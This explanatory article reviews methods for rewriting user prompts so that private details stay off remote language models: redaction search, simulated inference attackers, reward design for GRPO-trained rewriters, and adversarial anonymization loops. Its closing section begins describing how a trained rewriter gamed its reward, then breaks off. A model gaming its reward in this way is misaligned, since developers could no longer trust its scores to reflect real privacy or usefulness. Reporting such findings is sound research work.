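The formula defines a separate minimum for each answering model, which is awkward for a local rewriter because the user may switch to another remote model or the provider may update the current one. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how much the models agreed. For each pair, they divided the number of spans redacted in both models' versions by the number redacted in either. Between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the overlap was 84.5% on ShareGPT and 98.5% on CaseHOLD.

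Some of that overlap is inevitable when most spans can be redacted for both models. Random redactions at the rates the search found would overlap by about 69% on ShareGPT and 98.5% on CaseHOLD. The ShareGPT result therefore shows real agreement about which details are dispensable, but the CaseHOLD result is almost uninformative. Agreement on abstraction was much lower, at 25.6% for the same two models on ShareGPT. A rewriter could probably learn a common set of redactions for several large models, but the choice of what to make vaguer would carry over less well. The redactions would not suit a very small model either, since the overlap between GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-0.5B on ShareGPT was only 14.6%.

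### Whether an attacker can recover the hidden details

Removing a word doesn't help much if the rest of the message reveals it. Zhou and colleagues therefore used two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as simulated attackers. Each attacker received a rewritten message and a list of the placeholders and general terms in it, and had to guess the original wording behind each one or answer "Unknown". Depending on the dataset, the attackers recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of redacted spans and 5.6% to 14.9% of abstracted ones.

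In a second test, the attackers had to guess details of given types, first from the original message and then from the rewrite. On WildChat, their first guess was right for 90.3% of names in the originals and for none in the rewrites. For jobs, the figure fell from 85.4% to 8.0%. The starting figures were high because the attackers could usually copy the answer from the message. From the rewrites, they still correctly guessed 14.0% of places in the legal questions. They also guessed 12.0% of genders in the medical ones, perhaps because some conditions affect only one sex.

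GPT-5 did little better when it tried to recover the hidden text from the rewrites made for it. On ShareGPT, it recovered 2.0% of redacted spans and 12.7% of abstracted ones.

The researchers take these results as support for redacting first and abstracting only when necessary. That is sensible advice, but the comparison isn't controlled. The search abstracts a span only when it can't find a passing version that redacts it, so the abstracted spans are often the ones most closely tied to the rest of the message. They might have been easier to guess even if they had been redacted. A fairer test would compare redaction and abstraction on the same spans.

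The attackers also had to recover the original wording, so guessing "early thirties" for "34" didn't count, even though it would have revealed something useful. Unlike Lermen and colleagues' agents, they could not search the web, and they could not see the user's account or earlier messages. The test covered only hidden details, although the retained ones can identify a person in combination. Low recovery rates therefore show that the text alone rarely reveals the missing words, but someone might still be able to identify the writer.

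### Why models disclose too much when they choose directly

A rewriter on the nurse's computer can't run the search, so it has to predict which details the remote model needs. Zhou and colleagues tested how well models do this without being trained for it. They gave each model a message, its spans and the replacement text for each action, and asked for the most private choices that could be made without lowering the quality of the reply. Eight of the nine models gave usable answers, and the ninth, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could not follow the required format.

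On everyday requests, the predictions were far from the search results. These are Zhou and colleagues' figures for ShareGPT, as percentages of spans:

| Model | Redacted by search | Redacted by prediction | Abstracted by prediction | Retained by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 13.8 | 55.7 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2 | 0.3 | 96.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.0 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 0.8 |
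| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.5 | 2.4 | 34.5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.3 | 1.2 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 68.4 | 0.5 | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Exaone Deep | 54.3 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 2.1 |

The result was similar on WildChat, where GPT-5 redacted 12.5% of spans by prediction and 89.7% by search. The gap was much smaller on the legal questions, at 86.6% by prediction and 98.8% by search.

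The researchers also compared each prediction with the version the search found for GPT-5. Most predictions disclosed more than that version, some hid more and made the task fail, and only a few matched it. A noticeable share, especially on open-ended requests, hid more and still passed, which confirms that the search doesn't always find the minimum disclosure.

The preference for abstraction matters more for some details than for others. Replacing an email address with "an email address" reveals no more than replacing it with "[EMAIL1]", so counting the first as worse exaggerates the problem. Replacing "Austin" with "a city in the U.S.", however, still reveals the country. The clearest failure in the table is keeping details word for word, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did for 63.1% of them.

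Zhou and colleagues suggest that models "may lack awareness of what information they actually need". Their best evidence is that the models preferred abstraction even though the instructions ranked redaction as more private. To test whether the prompt's wording caused this preference, they removed the clause telling the model to prefer a stronger action only if quality stayed the same. On ShareGPT, the share of spans that GPT-5 abstracted fell only from 55.7% to 55.1%. They conclude that the bias toward abstraction comes from the models rather than the prompt.

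That conclusion is too strong given their own results on MedQA, where removing the same clause cut GPT-5's abstractions from 41.5% to 14.3% and raised its redactions from 54.6% to 82.8%. So the wording had a large effect on at least one model and one kind of task. The researchers tried only two changes, both deletions. Adding worked examples, or explaining that the user's computer would restore the details in the reply, might have made more difference.

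The comparison also puts the predictors at a disadvantage, because the search can test one version after another and see the results, while a predictor gets a single attempt and no feedback. If a predictor can't tell whether the reply needs a detail, and its instructions are to protect the quality of the reply, making the detail vaguer is a reasonable compromise. The results for GPT-4.1-nano also cast doubt on the researchers' explanation. It redacted 51.7% of spans on ShareGPT, while the larger GPT-4.1 redacted almost none. It seems unlikely that the smaller model is so much better at predicting which details it needs, so the two models probably just differ in how they tend to edit text.

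These objections do not change the practical finding that a model small enough to run on a laptop, such as Qwen2.5-7B, does not redact enough when it is only given instructions. Zhou and colleagues propose training a small local predictor on the search results, but they did not train one.

### Later work

The newest of the nine models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. They may need fewer details to answer and may be better at choosing which details to keep. Several studies from 2026 bear on these questions, although none set out to repeat the comparison between search and prediction.

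*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested redaction on 514 human-written texts, with 187 security policies that specify what to remove. More advanced models removed more of the forbidden information but still had difficulty preserving the rest. This over-removal is the opposite of the error Zhou and colleagues saw most often. The tasks differ, since the policies specify what is sensitive, while Zhou and colleagues' predictors had to work out what was necessary. Together, the two studies suggest that better models will not automatically balance removal and preservation.

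*PromptGraph* (2026) replaces the search with a calculation on the user's device. A span gets a high privacy score if a detector recognises it as personal or if it would help someone infer a sensitive trait, so "prenatal vitamins" could score highly even though no list of identifiers would include it. The software also scores how pairs of spans are related, and uses both sets of scores to choose which spans to replace. All replacements are placeholders, so the method can't favour abstraction, but it also can't send "a city in the U.S.", the compromise that solved the nurse's problem.

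Predicting which details are needed may be easier when an agent fills in a form for an outside tool, because the form shows which fields the tool requires. *ToolMinimize* (2026) uses those requirements to remove unnecessary details. In a test with 307 tool calls from three models, it cut the estimated loss of privacy by 81.2% to 92.0%, and the agents still completed every task. The basic version could not edit free text, so if an email needed a body, it left the whole body unchanged, including an irrelevant mention of a "recent job loss". A version that also examined the text raised the reduction to between 85.1% and 95.6%.

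There is also new evidence that the minimum depends on the model. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, searched for the shortest set of worked examples that a prompt needs, without considering privacy. They shortened the examples by an average of 65.3% without changing the logical content of the output. Only some models could interpret the shortened prompts made for most other models. A local rewriter that works well with one remote model may therefore need retesting when the user switches to another.

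## Training the rewriter on text with labelled details

A rewriter that runs on the user's own computer has to be small, and small models redact too little when given only instructions. Developers can search for better instructions without changing the model, or they can train it on requests labelled with what the task needs. Better instructions came earlier and cost less, so training is worthwhile only if it works better.

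### How far prompting goes

In PAPILLON, the 2024 system from Li and colleagues, the local model has one instruction for writing the prompt that the remote model sees and another for combining the reply with the original request. An optimizer tried new wordings of both instructions over 200 trials, using 150 real requests for training and another 150 for validation. It kept the wordings that scored best, with points added for the quality of the reply and for a well-formed prompt, and subtracted for leakage.

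The test used 237 requests people had sent to ChatGPT, each with about three private details. The best version used Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. A judge model rated its final reply at least as good as ChatGPT's original reply on 85.5% of requests, while 7.5% of the private details reached the remote model. Before the search for better wording, these figures were 71.8% and 17.4%. The 7.5% is an average over details, so the share of users who leaked at least one was probably higher.

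Those were good results for 2024, but the remote model contributed less than they suggest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.5% when it answered the requests alone, so delegating to the remote model added four points. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% on the full requests and 77.2% on redacted ones. When Li and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo as the remote model, the pipeline still scored 83.8%, although GPT-3.5-turbo alone scored only 64.3% on the full requests.

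Better prompt wording didn't always protect privacy either. With a local model of one billion parameters, the search raised quality from 41.2% to 58.0% but also raised leakage from 27.8% to 39.3%, because a large enough gain in quality could outweigh extra leaks in the formula. Some rewrites also changed the task. In one case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the remote one a question about cheap ways to travel. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting alone might not be enough. *PrivacyPAD* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to delegation, attributes part of the problem to rewriting the whole request at once, since removing every personal detail can break the links between sentences.

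In *Protecting Users From Themselves*, Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) divided the work into smaller prompted stages, a method later researchers call PUFT. The local model identifies the subject and the task, sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and removes or rewords the non-essential ones. The user can edit the result or go back to the original. In a study with 24 participants, 76.2% preferred the rewrites to the original requests.

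The automatic scores for PUFT need to be read with more caution. One user asked for a sarcastic Valentine's Day poem for his or her wife, Gili. The rewrite was a request for a poem for Gili. It left out the occasion and the fact that Gili is the user's wife but kept her name, and it still received the highest possible privacy score.

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) automates prompt writing for each task. It starts with a one-line instruction, which a model revises after reading feedback on its own outputs. Each task needs only 111 labelled examples for training and 111 for validation. On requests from the collection that Li and colleagues built, the method raised the privacy score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, from 82.3 to 98.0 and its utility score from 72.1 to 79.3. GPT-5 with an expert-written prompt scored 99.1 for privacy and 72.7 for utility.

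The same method did less well on medical exam questions, where the privacy score measured how far the rewrite's style differed from the original's. That score rose from 3.5 to 24.6, but the share of correct answers fell from 58.6% to 45.9%. As in PAPILLON, the search used an average of privacy and utility, so a gain in one could offset a loss in the other. Loiseau and colleagues list hard limits on leakage as future work.

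Their models had 24 to 30 billion parameters, which is more than most laptops can run comfortably. Smaller models have more trouble following a written policy. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, turned European privacy law into detailed instructions for a strong model. With these instructions, the model made 90% of trade secrets in the test safe, compared with under 5% for pattern matching, but they found that models below 20 billion parameters could not yet reason well enough to do this. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) reports that local models with detailed definitions in their prompts still removed harmless text or left private spans exposed. A laptop-sized rewriter therefore probably needs training as well as a good prompt.

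### Labels first, request second

To train a rewriter, Huang and colleagues built DelegateCI-Bench, a collection of 3,167 requests, each with a list of essential spans and a list of sensitive, non-essential ones. Real examples are hard to collect in bulk. Ngong and colleagues had found clear cases of unnecessary disclosure in 2,849 of 11,305 conversations, and few of those would show the same kind of detail being necessary for one task and irrelevant to another.

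Huang and colleagues therefore fixed the labels before anyone wrote the request. Their software draws a subject area from a list of 11, a task from a list of 20, and personal attributes from a list of 30. It also chooses whose details they are, such as the user's or a friend's. A set of rules then determines which attributes can be essential:

- For summaries, translations and computer code, none of them can.
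- For personal advice, one or two can, from a pool that suits the subject area.
- For a letter, a story or a poem, the name of the person it concerns must be essential.

The software deliberately makes 15% of cases harder. It may put the same kind of attribute on both lists but for different people, so that the user's medication matters and a sister's does not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a natural request that includes everything on both lists.

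GPT-4o checks the result by sorting the details again from the text alone. A request passes if GPT-4o puts at least 80% of the details from each list back in the correct list, and about 85% of requests pass. The paper's printed prompt for this check instead asks whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, so other researchers can't see exactly what GPT-4o had to do.

The general part of the benchmark has 2,217 requests, including some real messages from WildChat. A model scored about 50,000 messages and picked out 656 with unnecessary disclosures. GPT-4o labelled these, and 345 ended up in the benchmark. The benchmark's other 950 requests are medical exam questions. GPT-4o read each question with its worked solution, copied out the facts that decided the answer, and added personal details with no clinical relevance.

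Writing the labels first gives a rewriter many clear contrasts to learn from, but the rewriter also learns any assumptions built into the rules. The rule about names is questionable. In Zhou and colleagues' search, GPT-5 needed almost none of the names in one set of everyday requests, and the local computer put them back afterwards. A local model that combines the remote reply with the original request can also restore names, so a rewriter trained on these labels learns to send names that a placeholder could have hidden.

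The medical labels have a different weakness. GPT-4o had the answer when it chose the decisive facts, so it may have left out a symptom that mattered only for ruling out another disease. The remote model doesn't have the answer and may need that symptom.

### The reward

The reward for a rewrite has two cases:

reward = −1, if the rewrite is empty or leaks any non-essential span

reward = (share of essential spans kept)^α × length factor, otherwise

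A span counts as leaked if it meets either of two tests. The word test is met if all of the span's words appear in the rewrite, ignoring capitalisation and common words such as "the". The meaning test uses BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of words and can therefore detect some paraphrases. The same tests determine whether the rewrite has kept an essential span.

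The power α lies between 0 and 1, so the first essential span kept adds the most to the reward and each further one adds less. If α is 0.5 and a request has four essential spans, keeping one earns 0.50, two earns 0.71, three earns 0.87 and all four earns 1. Huang and colleagues used the power rather than the plain share of spans kept because each span adds little to that share when a request has many, and they feared the model would learn slowly at first.

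That argument is weakened by how GRPO works. It divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so it already magnifies differences that are uniformly small. The power does change the relative value of the spans, leaving only 0.13 of the reward for the fourth. The researchers did not report training with α set to 1, which would have shown whether the power helps.

The length factor stops the model from padding its rewrites with guesses to hit more essential spans. For each request, the target length is the length of a reference rewrite written by a stronger model. The factor is 1 up to the target and then shrinks as e^(1 − length ÷ target), so a rewrite at one and a half times the target keeps 61% of its reward and one at twice the target keeps 37%.

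Huang and colleagues used the reference rewrites only for their length. They could also have trained the model on these rewrites with supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. The study doesn't compare the two methods, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from GRPO and how much would have come from any training on this data.

Training started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. The model wrote eight rewrites of each request and went through the training data at most ten times. To keep the updates small, training gave no further reward for changing a rewrite's probability once it had moved more than 20% in the rewarded direction, and a mild penalty discouraged drift from the model's original behaviour.

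### Four rewrites of the nurse's request

Suppose α is 0.5 and the labels for the nurse's request list four essential spans: "antibiotics", "pregnant", "allergic to penicillin" and "sinus infection". (The general requests average 3.94 essential spans, more than the rules for personal attributes would produce, so the lists presumably include parts of the task itself.) The example uses a group of four rewrites instead of eight to keep the arithmetic short. The four rewards average 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.72.

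| Rewrite | Essential spans kept | Leak | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which antibiotics are safe for a sinus infection in someone allergic to penicillin?" | 3 of 4 | None | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| "Which antibiotics are safe for a pregnant nurse allergic to penicillin with a sinus infection?" | 4 of 4 | "nurse" | −1 | −1.70 |
| "What helps a sinus infection?" | 1 of 4 | None | 0.50 | 0.38 |
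| The first rewrite, padded to 1.5 times the target length | 3 of 4 | None | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The rewrite with the highest advantage leaves out the pregnancy. A remote model answering it might suggest doxycycline, which the English guideline lists only for patients who are not pregnant. The formula doesn't account for this danger because it gives every essential span the same weight. The only rewrite with all the medical facts gets the worst score because it reveals a job that millions of people have.

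GRPO also applies a rewrite's advantage to every token in it, so the update makes "pregnant" less likely along with "nurse". The model can learn to treat the two words differently only from other groups, in which rewrites mention the pregnancy without leaking anything. A rewrite with all four facts and no leak would get the full reward of 1, but the model has to produce one by chance before training can reinforce it.

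The vague third rewrite has a positive advantage only because the leaking rewrite lowers the average. Without the leaking rewrite, the other three would have advantages of 1.41, −0.78 and −0.63, in the order of the table. So training favors vague rewrites early on, when leaks are common, and discourages them once leaks become rare.

The size of the penalty also discourages the rewriter from including more. A leak-free rewrite with three of the four essential spans gets a reward of 0.87. Adding the fourth raises the reward to 1, but if the longer text fails the leak test, the reward drops to −1. On average, adding the span raises the reward only if the risk of a leak is below about 7%. With α at 1, the limit would be 12.5%. The penalty and the power therefore both encourage the rewriter to leave out the last essential fact, which is a problem when it rewrites medical questions.

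A fixed penalty also scores a rewrite that leaks one hobby the same as one that leaks a name, an address and a diagnosis. If all eight rewrites of a request leak something, they all score −1 and the model learns nothing from that request, even if some of them removed nearly everything they should have. If the model leaks something in nine out of ten rewrites of a request, this would happen in about 43% of groups.

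*MemPrivacy* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit in the related task of finding private spans. Its developers first fine-tuned a small model on 26,000 labelled examples, then applied GRPO on 1,000 more, with the F1 score as the reward. A model that finds four out of five spans scores better than one that finds two, but it can still score well if it misses the span that identifies the user.

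### What the trained rewriter achieved

Huang and colleagues tested on 1,600 held-out requests, with GPT-4o as the remote model. The table shows their results, in percent, with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model that writes the final answer. PAPILLON and PUFT also used Llama-3.1-8B as their rewriter. Presidio had no local model, so GPT-4o's reply to the masked text was the final answer.

| Method | General: requests with a leak | General: essential spans kept | General: utility | Medical: requests with a leak | Medical: essential spans kept | Medical: utility |
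|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full request | – | – | 100 | – | – | 79.5 |
| Local model only | – | – | 87.2 | – | – | 60.7 |
| Presidio | 89.6 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 1.8 | 95.3 | 64.2 |
| PAPILLON | 3.0 | 52.4 | 92.2 | 46.7 | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| PUFT | 5.1 | 40.6 | 92.7 | 28.5 | 41.9 | 62.8 |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0 | 59.8 | 94.3 | 4.2 | 71.0 | 66.7 |

For general requests, utility is the percentage of requests for which a judge rated the final answer at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the full request, so GPT-4o scores 100 by definition. For medical questions, utility is the percentage answered correctly.

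Training made the biggest difference on the medical questions. The trained rewriter leaked identifying details far less often than the two prompted methods and kept more of the facts that decided the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered more questions correctly without outside help than PAPILLON did with its rewrites.

The general results are closer. Both prompted methods leaked on fewer requests than the trained rewriter, although PAPILLON's figure of 3.0% may be a misprint. It is hard to reconcile with the same table's figure of 4.6% for individual details leaked. The trained rewriter kept more of what the task needed, but it still lost two in five essential spans.

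It also had fewer than half as many parameters as the Llama model behind the prompted methods. When Huang and colleagues ran those methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PAPILLON leaked on 38.5% of general requests and PUFT on 19.8%. A good prompt may be enough for someone with a powerful computer and everyday questions, but training matters more when the rewriter has to be very small or the questions contain a lot of medical detail.

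Another useful baseline is the local model working alone, when the user sends nothing. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, the trained rewriter added 7.1 points of utility on general requests and 6.0 points on medical ones. With a weaker local model of 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were larger, at 17.7 and 7.2 points. On the medical questions, the combined system still scored nearly 13 points below GPT-4o with the full question.

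The test favoured the trained rewriter because, unlike the prompted methods, it had practised on requests made by the same process as most of the test requests. The main results also combine the real WildChat messages with the synthetic ones, so they don't show how well the training carried over to messages people actually typed. The researchers had collected the real messages to measure this, and a separate row for them would have been more informative than the average.

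Presidio's low leak rate on the medical questions is probably not a misprint, since the original table also shows it leaking only 0.6% of individual medical details. If the details GPT-4o added were mostly of the types on Presidio's list, the medical set is a good test of whether a rewriter keeps clinical facts, but it doesn't test well whether the rewriter removes the less obvious personal details that Presidio misses elsewhere.

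All these leak rates come from the same word and meaning tests that supplied the reward, so the rewriter was trained to do well on them. A judge model that also checked for details a reader could infer or piece together from several clues found a privacy problem in most of the rewrites.

### Training with part of the reward removed

Huang and colleagues retrained the rewriter twice, once without the privacy penalty and once without the reward for essential spans.

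| Reward used in training | General requests with a leak | Medical essential spans kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 8.0% | 71.0% |
| No privacy penalty | 49.7% | 83.0% |
| No reward for essential spans | 3.3% | 29.9% |

Without the privacy penalty, the model copied much more of the request. It kept more of the medical facts, but it leaked six times as often on general requests. The researchers describe copying as the dominant behaviour, but the length factor probably made the model drop some of the text, since it leaked on half of the requests and a plain copy would have leaked on almost all of them.

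Without the reward for essential spans, the rewriter's safest strategy was to write almost nothing. General leaks fell from 8.0% to 3.3%, so a developer who looked only at leakage would have chosen this version, but it lost 70% of the medical facts.

These two runs show that the main terms oppose each other and that the rewriter needs both. They don't show that −1 is the right penalty, since a smaller one, or one that grew with the number or seriousness of the leaks, might have let the rewriter keep more of the essential spans at the same leak rate.

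### Details the user never gave

The judge also checked the rewrites for sensitive details that the original request did not support. It found them in 6.6% of the trained rewriter's outputs and 9.2% of PAPILLON's. Training on labelled spans may have reduced the problem slightly, but the reward does not penalize invented details unless they make the text too long.

In the published example, the rewrite of a medical question mentions a child's pet Chihuahua that is not in the printed question. The judge counted the dog as an invention, but the rewriter may have copied it from a longer version of the question. GPT-4o was supposed to add irrelevant personal details to every medical question, yet the printed one has none. The rewrite also refers to an ECG pattern "on the next page", and the printed question mentions no page. If so, the rewriter leaked a detail from its input, and the judge compared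 the rewrite with the wrong text. Checking a few dozen of these cases by hand would show how much of the 6.6% is real invention.

The prompt in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) has the model generalize details but never invent them. It allows "my husband and I have a dog" to become "my partner and I have a dog", but not "my partner and I have a cat". The reward for a trained rewriter could similarly include a penalty for any personal detail that the request does not imply. Word matching couldn't identify those details, because neither "partner" nor "cat" appears in the original sentence. The developer would need a model that can judge whether one statement follows from another, and that model's mistakes would affect the rewriter's training.

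### What matching words can and cannot teach

Word matching is fast, uses almost no compute and gives the same result every time, which helps when training has to score eight rewrites of every request. It works well for teaching a model to drop a phrase that appears on a list. Its weaknesses come from treating a span as a set of words.

The word test can miss a leak if the rewrite drops one word of a listed detail. If the list contains "Larkfield Hospital", a rewrite containing "a nurse at Larkfield" passes the word test, and any penalty depends on the meaning test. The word test can also penalize harmless text. If the nurse had mentioned that she is single, "single" would be on the list, and a rewrite containing "a single dose" would score −1.

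The test for essential spans checks only whether the words appear, not how they are used. A rewrite that described the nurse as "not allergic to penicillin" would get full credit for keeping "allergic to penicillin". The remote model might then recommend penicillin, which could harm her. The reward also doesn't distinguish between levels of detail. If the labels list "34-year-old" as essential, "adult" fails the test even though it is the better rewrite.

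The exemption for sensitive spans that share words with essential ones weakens training on the difficult cases that the benchmark deliberately includes. For example, a user might ask about her own metformin and mention that her sister takes it too. The sister's medication is on the non-essential list, but it shares a word with an essential span, so the reward doesn't penalize sending it. The reward therefore doesn't train the rewriter to tell the two people apart when their details are most alike.

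The meaning test should catch paraphrases, but the published formula makes that doubtful too. It uses the precision version of BERTScore, which by the usual convention matches each word of the rewrite to its closest word in the span and averages the similarity scores. Most words in a long rewrite have nothing to do with the span, so one paraphrased secret would barely raise the average. Matching each word of the span to its closest word in the rewrite would avoid this. The formula may just list its two texts in an unusual order, and checking the released code would show whether it does.

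Even a perfect paraphrase detector would miss details that a reader can infer. If someone asks for a vegetarian meal plan and the rewriter removes "pregnant" but leaves "prenatal vitamins", the reward is unaffected because no listed span has leaked. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is weak against such inferences. A list of spans can't fix this, because the clue may be a phrase that nobody thought to label. Some developers therefore base the reward on what another model can still guess from the rewrite, as in *GRASP* (2026).

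## Training the rewriter against a simulated attacker

Developers can give a rewrite to a simulated attacker, like the ones Zhou and colleagues used for testing, instead of checking it against a list of spans. Anything the attacker can infer about the writer's age, job or home town counts as a leak. This approach best suits public comments, where a stranger may try to work out who wrote them. Researchers first used simulated attackers to guide large models' rewriting, and later to train small models.

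### The loop between attacker and anonymizer

*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment about the "left shark", a nickname from the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show. The writer mentions walking past to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so masking tools leave it unchanged, but anyone who knows the show was in Glendale, Arizona, can tell where the writer lived.

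Their method, adversarial anonymization, gives one model the role of attacker and another the role of anonymizer:

1. The attacker reads the text, guesses each trait on a fixed list and explains which clues it used.
2. The anonymizer receives the guesses and explanations and edits the passages that gave the traits away. (Its prompt is the one that lets "my husband" become "my partner".)
3. The attacker tries again on the new text, without seeing earlier versions.

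The loop ends when the attacker can infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

The researchers tested this on comments from 426 real Reddit profiles, with eight traits: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original comments, and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial masking tool, Azure, had edited them. After five rounds of the loop with GPT-4 in both roles, it inferred 41.6% correctly. When GPT-4 edited the comments for five rounds without the attacker's explanations, it hid less than it did in two rounds with them.

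Some of the remaining 41.6% is less worrying than it sounds. After three rounds, the attacker could still name the country in 46.1% of cases but the city in only 1.3%, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking. Some correct guesses also came from stereotypes. If a comment discusses shades of lipstick, the attacker guesses that a woman wrote it, even after the anonymizer has removed every direct reference to her sex. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such a text counts as anonymous. This matters for training because penalizing the rewriter for these guesses pushes it to remove the topic itself.

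In one study, 50 participants rated the loop's texts much more readable than Azure's, at 0.89 versus 0.38 out of 1. But the loop's scores for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

The loop also has the practical flaw that the user has to send the original text to GPT-4. An open model with 70 billion parameters did nearly as well, but few people have a computer that can run it.

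### Teaching a small model to run the loop

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, transferred the loop to a model with eight billion parameters, using a method they call SEAL. They first ran the loop with GPT-4o for up to three rounds on comments by 275 invented people, so that no real person's text went to GPT-4o. Each run produced a trajectory, meaning the original comment and its successive rewrites, with the attacker's guesses and a utility assessment for every version.

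The researchers then used these trajectories to fine-tune Llama-3-8B to rewrite a text, infer traits from it and judge a rewrite's utility. The rewriting examples pair a text with a later version that is more private and at least as useful. One version is more private than another if the attacker infers fewer traits from it, or the same number with less confidence.

The next step was DPO on pairs of rewrites from the same trajectory. The preferred rewrite in each pair is again more private and at least as useful as the other. With GPT-4 as the test attacker, fine-tuning alone cut inference accuracy (the share of traits the attacker gets right) from 0.625 to 0.458. Adding DPO cut it to 0.379, while utility fell only from 0.952 to 0.931.

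The small model has also learned to attack and to judge, so it can run the whole loop by itself. It infers traits from its own rewrite, revises the text and repeats. After three rounds, inference accuracy was 0.263 and utility was 0.862. Over five rounds, the small model hid more than the GPT-4o loop that had supplied its training data.

One test phrase was "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests that the writer is a software developer. SEAL changed it to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!" The rewrite hides the job and keeps the general sentiment but loses the joke.

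Every rewrite in SEAL's DPO pairs came from GPT-4o, so if the small model develops a recurring error that GPT-4o never made, no pair will correct it.

### Adding an evaluator for a specific task

SEAL measures utility in general terms, such as readability and preserved meaning, but a publisher often has a particular use in mind. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) adds an evaluator for that use to the loop. Its system, RUPTA, prepares texts for a program that classifies people by occupation, so it tries to keep clues to the person's job and hide everything else.

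RUPTA puts privacy strictly first. A privacy evaluator lists its most likely guesses for the fact to be hidden. As long as the true answer is on the list, another model edits the text to remove the clues that led to it. Once the true answer is off the list, that model tries to make the person's occupation clearer without bringing the answer back. A publisher who wants more protection can make the list longer.

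On a set of Reddit-style comments, an attacker inferred the hidden traits about equally often after RUPTA (35.8% of the time) and after the ordinary loop (35.4%). The occupation classifier was right on 58.5% of the original texts, 35.8% of RUPTA's and only 21.3% of the ordinary loop's. Knowing the task therefore preserved a good part of the classifier accuracy that the ordinary loop lost.

Of the attacker-based methods here, RUPTA comes closest to the task-necessity rule, but its evaluators need the true value of the hidden fact and the correct occupation in advance. This information is available to a publisher with a labelled collection, but not to a program that receives a new comment from a stranger.

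Yang and colleagues also trained smaller models on RUPTA's final texts, then used DPO to make them prefer those texts to the intermediate versions. DPO improved privacy but could make the occupation harder to classify. The researchers attribute this to RUPTA spending more of its steps improving privacy than restoring utility, so the smaller models mostly learn from the preference pairs to hide more.

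### The reward in GRASP

In August 2026, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh published *GRASP*, which replaces SEAL's DPO stage with GRPO. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) had already used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, with a reward for removing identifying details, preserving meaning and producing varied rewrites. GRASP adds an attacker to the reward.

Training starts from a Llama-3.1-8B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on SEAL's trajectories. They freeze one copy to serve as attacker and judge, and train another as the rewriter. For each of 5,000 training prompts, the rewriter produces eight versions and the frozen copy scores them. The rewriter therefore gets feedback on its own attempts, including kinds of rewrite that GPT-4o never produced.

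The reward has these parts:

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − traits guessed ÷ traits targeted) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence)

utility = average score for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility, if the rewrite is acceptable

reward = −1, otherwise

A rewrite is acceptable if its utility is at least 0.55 and its word count is between half and twice the original's. "Traits guessed" counts every confident guess, correct or not. If the attacker makes no confident guess, privacy is 1.

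Suppose two rewrites of the same comment have the following scores:

| | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| Traits guessed, out of eight | 3 | 1 |
| Average confidence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Privacy | 0.7 × 5/8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.558 | 0.7 × 7/8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.733 |
| Utility | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Rewrite B gets a much higher reward, although it is much less useful. At a given level of confidence, hiding one more trait adds 0.079 to the reward, while raising utility from the floor of 0.55 to a perfect 1 adds only 0.045. So hiding another trait raises the reward even if it ruins the text, as long as utility stays just above the floor. Hiding the last trait adds even more, because the confidence term also rises to its maximum. If rewrite B exposed nothing, its reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.96.

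With these weights, the floor is the text's main protection, but it is a weak one because it applies to the average of three scores. A fluent rewrite that invents nothing can score 1 on two of them and average 0.67 even if it preserves none of the original meaning. A separate floor for meaning would fix this.

The reward also does not depend on what a particular reader needs. If the nurse posted her question about antibiotics on a public forum, the word "pregnant" would reveal her sex, which is one of the eight traits. GRASP's reward would favour deleting the word, and the replies might then recommend the wrong drug. Health is not one of the eight traits, so the reward gives no credit for hiding her allergy. The researchers note that protecting different traits would require new trajectories and retraining.

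### How the rewriter gamed the reward

A model trained by reinforcement learning can score well in ways its developers did not intend. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh describe four such problems and add a remedy for each.

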